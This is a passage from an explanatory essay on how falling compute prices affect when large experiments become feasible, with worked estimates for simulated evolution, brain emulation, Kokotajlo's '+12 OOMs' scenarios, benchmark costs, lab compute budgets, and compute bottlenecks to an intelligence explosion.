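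Developers can also change parts of the training method during a run. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes switching a 375-billion-parameter model to a new data mixture partway through, with a 1,000-step adjustment period to keep it stable. Developers therefore have less reason to wait for better methods, although a new model design usually means starting again.

### A procedure for the experimenter

1. Estimate N by timing a small part of the job on the hardware the budget can buy. Allow for breakdowns. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's log for its OPT language model, whose developers couldn't train for more than a day or two at a time on 128 machines without a failure. *Computational Asteroseismology*, which discusses the 26-month rule from the experience of building a cluster for astronomy, recommends buying reliable parts, using as few machines as possible and drawing up a budget in time as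 well as in dollars.
2. Calculate the critical run length from the growth rate of whatever limits the job. Include algorithmic progress only if the job can benefit from it.
3. Start at once if N is below the critical run length. If it is above, see whether renting more chips or upgrading during the run would help.
4. Estimate what an earlier result is worth. Frenkel accepts that trying to solve an important problem before the competition is a valid reason to start a massive simulation.
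5. If waiting still looks best, repeat the estimate whenever a new chip comes out, and start once the job would take less than the critical run length. This avoids having to forecast the starting date years ahead.

A university group with $520,000 could buy 20 H100s. The experiment priced earlier, which needs a thousand H100s for a year, would take 50 years on those chips. At 49% growth, the group would finish soonest by waiting seven and a half years and then computing for two and a half, for a total of ten years. At 20% growth, it would finish soonest by waiting 12 years, and the total would be almost 18.

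### Running a pilot first

A group that faces such a wait should consider running a much smaller version of the experiment now. Frenkel argues for scaling down first, because doubling the width of a three-dimensional simulation requires at least eight times as much computation, while halving it requires only about an eighth as much. If the halved system behaves like the original, the researcher has some evidence that size doesn't affect the results.

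A pilot can also show that the full run isn't worth doing. It saves money on average if the chance of this is greater than the pilot's share of the full cost. For an experiment with $6.5 million in chip costs, a pilot at 1% of the scale costs $65,000. If it has a 10% chance of revealing a fatal flaw, it saves $650,000 on average. A 1% pilot of a ten-year job takes about five weeks, so it fits easily into a 40-month wait.

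AI developers routinely work this way. Magic trained models of four sizes, each using about ten times as much computation as the last, and fitted a curve to predict how larger ones would perform. The three smaller runs together used about 11% as much computation as the largest. K2-Horizon's developers used small-scale results to choose the settings for their final runs.

A pilot now is better than a full run later if the trend across runs of several small sizes would answer the question, if someone has to make a decision before the full run could finish, or if the main uncertainty is whether the method works at all.

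Some problems appear only at full size. Sirovatka and colleagues trained two smaller models to test their data, design and equipment, but their first attempts at the large model were still unstable. The fault was in the part that routes each token to sections of the model, and they had to change how it balances the load. Predicting what a larger model will be able to do is harder still. OpenAI writes that it was not at all clear in advance that particular abilities would appear at particular levels of perplexity. Small runs can improve an experiment's method and cost estimate, but finding out whether a new ability appears at a certain scale requires a run at that scale.

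## Estimating which very large AI experiments come within reach

Some questions can be answered only by running an experiment at full size, and a few of these experiments would cost far more than anyone can afford. Researchers have estimated how many operations it would take to simulate evolution until intelligence appears, or to simulate a human brain. A forecaster can use such an estimate to work out roughly when the experiment will become affordable, or to find that cheaper chips alone will never make it affordable.

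### The procedure

1. Estimate the size of the experiment in FLOP. For a simulation, multiply the number of things simulated by the operations each needs per simulated second, and then by the number of simulated seconds.
2. Divide by what a stated budget buys now. At the prices given earlier, an H100 costs about $7,100 a year including electricity and performs at most 3.16 × 10^22 FLOP in that time. That makes 4.4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, so $1 billion buys 4.4 × 10^27.
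3. Convert the gap into doublings with log2, and multiply by the doubling time to get years.
4. Check the limits. On the best possible silicon, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $1 billion pays for about 10^31 operations on 16-bit numbers or 1.7 × 10^32 on 4-bit numbers. Then apply the earlier check for serial steps.
5. List what the experiment needs besides computing power, such as data, or a test that recognizes success.

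Below the energy limit, even large errors in the first step shift the estimated date only moderately. At one doubling every two years, an experiment that is ten times as large as estimated becomes affordable about seven years later. A budget ten times as large makes it affordable about seven years earlier.

### Simulating evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, so some philosophers and technologists have concluded that engineers could produce it too, if necessary by running the same process on a computer. They would use a genetic algorithm, a program that tests a population of candidate designs, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats.

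In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimate how much computing it would take to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. They count only the activity of nervous systems, because an engineer doesn't have to reinvent the chemistry of cells. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, that makes 10^24 neurons, and allowing another factor of ten for all other animals brings the total to 10^25. The simulation covers a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed.

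The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per neuron for each simulated second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behavior realistically, takes 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into many compartments multiplies the Hodgkin-Huxley figure by 1,000 to 10,000. Treating groups of neurons as single units takes 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the simple model.

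Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a computer would need 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s to simulate the evolution of nervous systems in a year, though the figures they give put the low end at about 10^34. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. They write that a century of Moore's law would not close the gap. At the rate they cite, computing power grows tenfold every 6.7 years, or by a factor of 10^15 in a century, which would bring that supercomputer's speed to 10^31 FLOP/s, the bottom of their stated range.

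Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, got a much smaller number. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.) She assumes that the average ancestor over the whole period was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm. About 10^21 nematodes are alive at any time, and she estimates 10^4 FLOP/s for each, since the best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons). The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. Multiplying the number of nematodes, the FLOP/s for each and the number of seconds gives 10^41 FLOP.

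The table puts both estimates in the same units, using the 302 neurons of the best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*.

| | Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at one time | 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 |
| FLOP per neuron per second | 1,000 | 33 |
| Simulated time in seconds | 3 × 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10^44 | 10^41 |

As an independent check, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, converts the energy that animals used into operations at the efficiency of the human body or brain. This gives upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. The bounds depend on an estimate of how many operations a human brain performs, which is very uncertain.

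With a budget of $1 billion, Cotra's total is 44 doublings away, or 89 years at one doubling every two years, and Shulman and Bostrom's total for simple neurons is 56 doublings away, or 112 years. But energy would stop the doublings long before either date. Even with 4-bit operations on the best possible silicon, Cotra's 10^41 operations take 2 × 10^25 joules, which is about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in four years. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost 5,000 times the world's annual economic output.

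The experiment also fails the serial check. To simulate a billion years in one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than real time. If it advances each neuron in steps of one millisecond, it has to complete a step every picosecond, in which light travels only 0.3 millimeters. Adding chips doesn't help, because the steps must run one after another. If each step took a more realistic microsecond to compute, the run would take a million years.

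### Shortcuts and hidden costs

Nobody would run the simulation in this form. Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which natural selection is an inefficient search for intelligence:

- Most selection acts on other traits, such as resistance to parasites.
- Larger or more capable brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them.
- In deadly environments, animals die before learning pays off.
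- Populations get stuck at designs that no small change improves.
- The same lethal mutations keep recurring.

An engineer could select directly for intelligence, using a series of increasingly hard tests. Cotra adds that an animal's survival is a very noisy measure of its abilities, and that population sizes depend on how much food a habitat provides, so populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

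Existing AI is evidence that large shortcuts exist. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II at a high level, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. By Cotra's count, this is less than the computation in one second of evolution. If engineers needed as much computation as evolution did to produce a given ability, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals.

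But nobody knows how large the savings would be. Shulman and Bostrom write that they could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Taking these off Cotra's total shows how little can be concluded:

| Savings over evolution | Remaining FLOP | When $1 billion could pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 10^36 | Never on silicon |
| 10^10 | 10^31 | In about 22 years, at the energy limit for 16-bit numbers |
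| 10^25 | 10^16 | Now, with ten seconds on one H100 |

The last row is hard to believe, since someone would probably have stumbled on such a method already. The first two rows are both plausible, but the experiment never comes within reach in one and does so in about two decades in the other. Research into how much computing power a clever search can save would therefore improve the forecast far more than a better estimate of chip prices.

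All these totals leave out the animals' environment, which a programmer would also have to simulate. In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, another exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant raises this objection to Cotra's figure, and someone replies with an estimate of the extra computation. If the environment gets about as much computing power as the brains, and only 10 billion human-sized creatures need detailed surroundings, each creature gets 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic graphics. Shared among 10^21 worms, the same computing power comes to only 10,000 FLOP/s per worm. Giving each worm the equivalent of a modest graphics card, 10^11 FLOP/s, would raise the total to about 10^48 FLOP.

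Shulman and Bostrom think a realistic world is probably unnecessary and may even be a poor choice. AI programs already learn in simple games and in abstract mathematics, and an artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning more directly than a savanna did. This is plausible, but a simple world may also allow simple tricks that score well, and an evolving population would find those first. Cotra mentions that the estimate may also leave out the computing needed to simulate DNA, which for early animals with very few neurons might be more than the nervous system needs.

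### The luck of one planet

The fact that evolution produced intelligence on Earth doesn't show that a similar process would usually succeed. People who ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve necessarily live on a planet where it did, and this would be true even if it happened on only one planet in 10^1000. This is called an observer selection effect, and the objection based on it gives Shulman and Bostrom's paper its subtitle.

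The figure of 10^41 FLOP covers one planet's history. If one such history in a million leads to human-level intelligence, an experimenter should expect to pay for a million of them.

How serious the problem is depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. Intelligence that evolves easily produces many more observers, so this rule favors easy evolution even with little fossil evidence, which some philosophers find suspicious. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random pick from the observers who actually exist. The existence of humans is then only weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily, and the conclusion has to rest on the details of evolutionary history.

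Those details are partly encouraging. Octopuses, crows and elephants each evolved considerable intelligence, and they share only a flatworm-like ancestor with one another. Since observers did not have to descend from octopuses, selection effects don't explain why octopuses are clever. In slides on the subject, Shulman lists three possible explanations:

1. Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once nervous systems exist.
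2. Animals like crows evolve easily, but the step from there to humans is very unlikely.
3. The common ancestor happened to have an unusually extensible nervous system, and that was the lucky step.

If the second is right, an experimenter could use all 10^41 operations and evolve only something like a crow. If the third is right, the experiment might work only if it started from a nervous system copied from nature. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many ways intelligence could be hard to evolve, but that evolving it could still be extremely hard.

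Cotra gives a 90% probability that training transformative AI with the methods of 2020 would take no more computation than evolution did. She gives only a 10% probability that the evolution estimate is the best guide, because she expects methods that need less computation to work.

### Emulating a human brain

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings at a chosen level of detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. The next table shows what it takes to run a human brain emulation for one simulated year at the speed of a living brain, based on about 86 billion neurons and Shulman and Bostrom's figures for computing power per neuron.

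| Level of detail | FLOP/s for the brain | FLOP for one year | Cost on H100s at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neurons | 9 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^21 | $600 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 1 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^24 | $730,000 |
| Many compartments per neuron | 10^20 to 10^21 | 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^28 | $730 million to $7 billion |

By this count, the first two rows are already affordable and the third is at most a few doublings away from fitting a billion-dollar budget. But *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) names memory capacity and the links between chips, rather than arithmetic, as the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammal brains. It estimates that simulating a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory and from 0.3 million FLOP/s for a point model to 4 million for a five-compartment model.

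If human neurons needed no more than mouse neurons, 26 to 340 H100s could do the arithmetic for a human brain at reduced precision, but holding the 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of data would take 16,000 to 32,000. That raises the cost of a year's run to $115 million to $230 million. This estimate is probably too low, since human neurons tend to have more connections than mouse neurons. Because memory determines how many GPUs are needed, a forecast should extrapolate memory per dollar, which improves much more slowly than arithmetic per dollar.

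Researchers have already used large clusters to simulate networks of very simplified neurons close to the size of a human brain. These simulations test whether the hardware can handle that scale. They don't reproduce the connections in any real person's brain, because nobody knows how all of those neurons are connected.

The largest piece of human brain mapped down to individual synapses is about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked the computer's tracings of 104. The largest mapped piece of mouse brain is also a cubic millimeter, about 0.2% of the brain, with 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Complete maps exist only for much smaller animals, such as *C. elegans* and the fruit fly.

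Mapping a brain means cutting it into slices tens of nanometers thick, photographing them with electron microscopes and tracing every neuron from slice to slice. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 estimate for a whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 microscopes about five years. Checking the tracing by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

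AI has since made the checking much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues write that newer tracing programs make at most a tenth as many of the most important errors, and that checking now costs about as much as imaging. Cheaper computing therefore helps to collect the missing data as well as to run the simulation. But the images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes), at least 2,000 times as much as those of a mouse brain. If imaging costs grew in proportion, imaging a human brain would cost between $400 billion and $840 billion.

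Even a perfect wiring diagram would lack much of the information needed to model a brain. Electron microscope images show little about which chemicals a synapse uses or how strongly it acts. Researchers could fill some of these gaps by recording the living brain, but no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time. The best recordings so far cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about half of the neurons in *C. elegans*, and they are usually too slow to catch individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal will remain extremely difficult, so researchers would have to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behavior from its structure.

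Computing power alone achieves little in brain emulation, as the worm *C. elegans* shows. Simulating its 302 neurons at Hodgkin-Huxley detail takes 3.6 × 10^8 FLOP/s, which any phone can supply, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, the best models reproduce specific behaviors of the worm, but nobody has a complete emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away", and almost none of that time is needed for chips to get faster.

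### A trillion times more computing power

Both examples start from an experiment and ask how much computing it needs. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, turned the question around. (OOM stands for order of magnitude.) He imagined that in 2016 all computers had suddenly become a trillion times as fast, with memory and data links to match, and asked what AI researchers could have built by the end of 2020. The largest projects of the time, such as AlphaStar and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, used about 10^23 FLOP, so their counterparts would have used about 10^35. He proposed five projects:

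- OmegaStar is AlphaStar enlarged ten million times, to about the size of a human brain. It trains on 30,000 computer games, then on predicting text and video, and finally on conversations with billions of people.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a language model with 10^17 parameters, trained on all the world's text, audio and video. Users build a library of functions from it, such as checking a fact or searching the web, and combine them into "bureaucracies" that split large tasks into small ones. An evolutionary search then improves 50,000 such bureaucracies over 50,000 generations.
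- Crystal Nights is simulated evolution in a virtual world. At 10^35 FLOP, it has to be a million times as efficient as Cotra's estimate for natural evolution.
- Skunkworks applies the computing power to engineering. Simulations become a million times as detailed, and a search tries 1,000 variants of each design over 1,000 generations. Kokotajlo cites antennas that NASA flew in space after a similar search had designed them. A pair of these reached 93% efficiency in tests, compared with 38% for a contractor's conventional design.
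- Neuromorph starts from a brain scan, fills in the missing details at random in a biologically plausible way, and runs the result for a simulated year. It repeats this for 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations, keeping whatever works better. This is a way around the missing data, since the result doesn't have to resemble the person who was scanned.

Kokotajlo estimated a 90% chance that at least one project of this kind would have led to transformative AI, then lowered it to 80% after hearing objections. Cotra's forecast depends on the same question. Her best guess was about a 50% chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough with the methods of 2020. Raising this to 80% and leaving the rest of her model unchanged moves the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

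One reviewer objected that the argument matters only if a trillionfold increase in computing could arrive soon. In *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo replies that he doesn't assume it could. The thought experiment is used to estimate how much computing is enough, while predicting when people will have it takes a separate forecast of prices, budgets and algorithms. If 10^35 operations are very likely enough, a smaller number probably has a fair chance of being enough too.

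### Operations and abilities

Another reviewer on the forum LessWrong made the more damaging criticism that Kokotajlo's examples describe what goes into each project but leave readers to imagine the result. Nobody knows whether fifty thousand generations would be enough for anything in particular, because nobody has measured how the abilities of such bureaucracies grow with the number of generations. The reviewer also noted that a small version of Amp, with about 1,600 bureaucracies and 1,600 generations, would have fitted into GPT-3's training budget, so people could already have tested the idea if it was promising.

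The operation counts are also sensitive to assumptions. The figure for Amp is based on the language model processing one token per call. If each call takes 1,000 tokens, the evolutionary search would need roughly 5 × 10^37 FLOP, hundreds of times the whole budget. Training data would also be a problem for GPT-7, which would need 10^17 tokens, about 2,400 times as many as the 41-trillion-token training run discussed earlier.

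Another commenter used the worm to challenge Neuromorph. Running 100 simulated worms for a day in each of 100 generations takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which costs about seven cents on H100s. The commenter asked why nobody has produced a convincing worm this way if selection among brain-like networks works so well. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, since their genes can specify each of the 302 neurons separately, and that researchers have mostly tried to copy the worm rather than breed something equally capable. He still gave Neuromorph the lowest chance of the five. His answer may be right, but since each attempt would cost about seven cents, running the experiment would be better than debating it.

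Progress since 2021 supports Kokotajlo's view of the projects closest to ordinary AI. Language models now search the web, write and run programs, and divide work among copies of themselves, much as he described for Amp. Genewein and colleagues list recent results from such systems, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checked proofs, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. AI systems have also evolved faster methods for multiplying matrices and improved circuits for production chips, which resembles Skunkworks on a small scale.

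These systems needed far less than a trillionfold increase, and none required 10^35 operations. A leading training run of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP uses roughly 700 times as much computation as GPT-3's. If algorithms improved threefold a year for six years, they contributed another factor of about 700. Together, the two factors make up almost six of the twelve orders of magnitude.

Critics can cite the same record. Kokotajlo asked what researchers could do with more computing power and the ideas of 2020, but half of the increase in effective compute came from new ideas. AI has not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, so his actual prediction remains untested. Nobody has bred intelligence in a virtual world or from a randomized brain scan, and researchers know no more than they did in 2021 about how the abilities produced by those projects would depend on the number of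 operations.

For language models, researchers have measured part of that relation. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to training runs of different sizes, predict how errors fall as training compute grows. Genewein and colleagues caution that these laws hold over a limited range and that simple versions sometimes fail. They also think it is impossible to say whether exponential growth in effective compute will produce exponential or merely linear growth in abilities. The critics' demand is therefore a good rule for any such forecast, and cheap pilot runs can help meet it. The GPT-3-sized version of Amp would cost about $70,000 on H100s today.

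### When a trillionfold increase would arrive

A factor of a trillion is 40 doublings, which would take 68 years at the rate Epoch AI measured for price-performance, one doubling every 1.7 years. But silicon chips can't improve that much, because the cost of electricity limits the fall in the cost of a fixed computation to about 2,400-fold. The remaining factor of about 400 million would have to come from other sources.

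A determined government could still conceivably pay for the electricity to run 10^35 operations. On the best possible silicon, a run with 4-bit numbers would use as much electricity as the world uses in about ten weeks, at a cost of $600 billion. With 16-bit numbers, it would use three years of the world's electricity and cost $9 trillion.

Using effective compute gives a very different date. If it grows tenfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use, it increases a trillionfold in 12 years. Better hardware contributes a factor of only about 130, which is within the silicon limit. Better algorithms contribute about 500,000, and larger budgets have to supply most of the rest, a factor in the tens of thousands. No company can sustain that growth in spending for long. With a fixed budget and costs that fall fourfold a year, a trillionfold increase takes 20 years.

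The right date depends on the project. Amp and OmegaStar would benefit from better ways to train neural networks, so 12 to 20 years is a reasonable estimate of the wait if algorithms keep improving that long. Better training methods for language models would not reduce the number of neurons Neuromorph has to simulate, so the hardware date and the energy limit apply to projects like it.

### Exhaustive program search

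The simplest way to turn computing power into AI would be to try every possible program. A program is a string of bits, so a machine can list all the strings from the shortest upwards, run each for a limited time and keep any that pass a test. This search needs no theory of intelligence and no training data beyond the test. It also suits parallel hardware, because the machine can test each program independently.

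The difficulty is that each added bit of length doubles the number of programs. If a test takes only 1,000 operations per program, which is very optimistic, $1 billion would pay for testing 4.4 × 10^24 programs. That is roughly every program of up to 81 bits, or about ten characters of text. If price-performance doubles every two years for fifty years, the same budget covers programs 25 bits longer, which adds three characters. If progress stops at the silicon limit, the gain is 11 bits. A trillion times more computing power would add 40 bits, or five characters.

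The human genome, which contains the instructions for growing a brain, would fill about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits. Much of it may have nothing to do with intelligence, but even if only a millionth of it mattered, that would be 6,000 bits. A search that gains one bit every two years would reach that length in about 12,000 years.

The billion-dollar search would also produce more than four trillion false successes if a random program had a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing the test by luck. A stricter test would eliminate more of them but take longer to run, and each doubling of the testing time would shorten the programs the search could cover by one bit.

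Shortening the description of a good program therefore saves a lot of computation. A programming language in which the wanted program is 25 bits shorter saves as much as fifty years of hardware progress would provide. Good guesses save even more. Suppose the program has 20 instructions, each chosen from 32 possibilities, giving 2^100 candidates. A language model that gives the correct next instruction half the time will write the whole program about once in 2^20 (a million) attempts. Even if each attempt takes a billion times as many operations as a blind guess, the model reduces the total computation by a factor of about 2^50, equivalent to a century of hardware progress.

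## What cheaper computing changes in AI research

Estimates like these assume that the experiment stays the same. But like Gustafson's group at Sandia, AI researchers tend to enlarge their experiments as computing gets cheaper. Old experiments become cheap, but the newest ones, which usually teach researchers the most, may cost as much as new experiments did before, or more.

### Falling prices and rising bills

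*The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT, measures both trends on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (bugs to fix in real software). The researchers calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price per token anyone charged at the time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell, leaving out models that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

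| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The factor of 5 to 10 a year given earlier comes from these results, though the software result is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. High scores also became cheaper much faster than low ones. On GPQA-Diamond, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7 for the lowest.

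Over roughly the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible because the best model keeps changing. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much of it, the old score costs a tenth of what it did, while the new record costs ten times what the old one did. Recent models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so they can cost more per question even when each token is cheaper.

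On GPQA-Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. On the other two benchmarks, record scores rose only 12% to 14% faster than scores adjusted for cost. These comparisons are rough because only five to seven models set a record on each benchmark.

The average cost of running a benchmark on AI models has stayed level or risen, and running SWE-bench Verified on some models costs thousands of dollars. A small academic group may not be able to afford to compare ten current models.

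### The falling cost of GPT-2

GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI trained in 2019, is an example of an old result that has become cheap to reproduce. Andrej Karpathy, who reran the 1989 digit-reading network, has estimated what the model originally cost to train and has repeatedly trained new models to match GPT-2. The last two costs in the table are his training times multiplied by $24 an hour, the rental price in January 2026.

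| Training run | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 (estimate) | 32 Google TPU v3 devices | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| Karpathy, July 2024 | 8 H100s | 24 hours | $672 |
| Karpathy, January 2026 | 8 H100s | 3.0 hours | $73 |
| The same with different training text, March 2026 | 8 H100s | 2.0 hours | $48 |
| The same with further changes, March 2026 | 8 H100s | 1.8 hours | $43 |

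The cost fell by a factor of about 1,000 in seven years, and little of that came from hardware. At the rental prices used for these figures, a dollar bought about six times as many 16-bit operations on an H100 in 2026 as on a TPU v3 in 2019, an increase of 30% a year. The remaining factor of about 160 came from software and data. Between July 2024 and March 2026, training time fell 13-fold on the same hardware, eight H100s.

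The contribution of better data is harder to isolate. Switching to a different collection of training text in March 2026 cut the time from 2.8 hours to 2.0, a factor of 1.4. Developers had learned to filter web text better before then, so the full contribution is probably larger.

Karpathy's 2026 models differ from GPT-2 in design and only have to match its average score on a set of tests. The estimated improvement depends on this choice of target. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) look at how long it takes to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 does. They credit algorithms with cutting this time 700-fold since 2019, over four times the factor the table gives for software and data.

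### How laboratories divide their computing

The price of a model's final training run excludes most of the cost of the research behind it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never released.

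By this estimate, OpenAI's research computing cost about ten times as much as its final runs. The ratio would probably be smaller if measured in operations, because chips stand idle more often during experiments. A company that copies a successful method can skip many of the failed attempts, so it should be able to spend a larger share of its computing budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

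Laboratories also need computing power to serve users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and development and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024.

The latest figures come from Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), serving paying customers took at most 27% of that spending, down from as much as 44% a year earlier. The outlet estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. These figures don't separate final training runs from experiments.

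AI laboratories have spent more on computing even as chips have improved. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while the performance that a dollar buys grew by about half each year. Most of the increase therefore came from larger budgets.

### When small experiments mislead

Small experiments often predict the results of large ones, and if they always did, researchers could save most of this money. In March 2026, Karpathy let an AI agent try changes to his training program for two days on a model with 12 layers. The agent found about 20 improvements, which also worked on the 24-layer model and shortened its training from 2.0 hours to 1.8, the last step in the table above. But the larger model had only twice as many layers, and a laboratory may want to predict the result of a run thousands of times as large as its tests.

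How much a method helps can depend on the size of the training run. In a 2025 paper cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and others estimated that pretraining algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year in small runs and 2.5-fold a year in the largest ones. Over seven years, those rates compound to a 17-fold improvement in small runs and a 610-fold improvement in the largest.

An extreme formula from Cunningham and colleagues shows how a test can miss an improvement completely:

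capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is the training compute, A is the quality of the algorithm, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose a researcher compares an algorithm of quality 1,000 with one of quality 2,000. In a test with T = 100, both give 100 × 100 = 10,000. In a run with T = 10,000, the first gives 10 million and the second 20 million. The small test therefore gives the researcher no reason to adopt the better algorithm. A technique can also help a small model but add nothing to a large one.

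Pilot runs of several sizes reduce this danger, but they can't rule out a change beyond the largest one.

The difference between scales may also reflect what researchers were looking for. Laboratories expected to train ever larger models, so they had little reason to search for methods that work best in small runs. If their computing power stopped growing, they might look for such methods and find them. The rapid progress on GPT-2, where people optimized for one small size, makes this more plausible.

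### The dispute over large experiments

Whether small experiments are enough matters most for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research. Such systems could find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, and those researchers would find still better algorithms. People who expect very rapid progress think this loop could continue without new hardware.

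*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that abundant AI labor would greatly speed up research, but less so in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. It is unclear how much this limit applies to AI research, because its experiments run on computers but the largest ones are very expensive. Some argue that good researchers can choose their experiments more carefully, design them better and learn more from small ones. Others reply that somebody eventually has to test an idea at full size, so extra researchers would have to wait for chips.

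Economists express this disagreement in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how much a firm shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor and σ is 2, the firm uses about 2% more computing per worker. One input can largely replace the other when σ is above 1, but a shortage of either limits the result when σ is below 1.

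Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this into a model of research:

rate of algorithmic improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of current algorithms, K is the computing power for research, and L is the labor of human and AI researchers. The function F combines K and L, and its shape depends on σ. The constant θ sets the overall pace, φ measures how past progress affects the next discovery, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work.

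If σ is below 1 and K stays fixed, adding AI researchers cannot raise F above a certain ceiling. Runaway growth would then require φ to be above 1, in which case each advance would make the next so much easier that human researchers alone could cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, runaway growth requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, which earlier studies found possible.

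To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared wages with the rental price of computing and looked at each laboratory's research computing per employee. This gave σ = 2.58, so labor and computing appeared to be good substitutes.

They then replaced the amount of computing with the number of experiments a laboratory could run on models nearly as large as its largest. The estimate became −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers does not help without more large experiments.

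The two results conflict because the price of an operation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If computing was getting cheaper, they seem to have chosen to buy more of the cheaper input. But if each useful experiment was getting more expensive, even relative to wages, the growing share suggests that laboratories couldn't do without those experiments.

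Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio in a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's figures for the same year imply that research and other development cost about nine times as much as the final training runs. The error could change the estimates of σ if the true ratio varied over the years, but not if it was constant. The estimate based on large experiments is especially vulnerable because the assumption keeps the number of those experiments constant.

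The higher estimate also depends on how computing prices are calculated, and a different method lowers it from 2.58 to below 1, at 0.89. Adding the size of the laboratory's training runs to the calculation also changed σ, which should not have happened if the amount of computing were the right measure. Giving randomly chosen research teams more people or more chips could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but describe it as expensive.

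### Evidence from 2026

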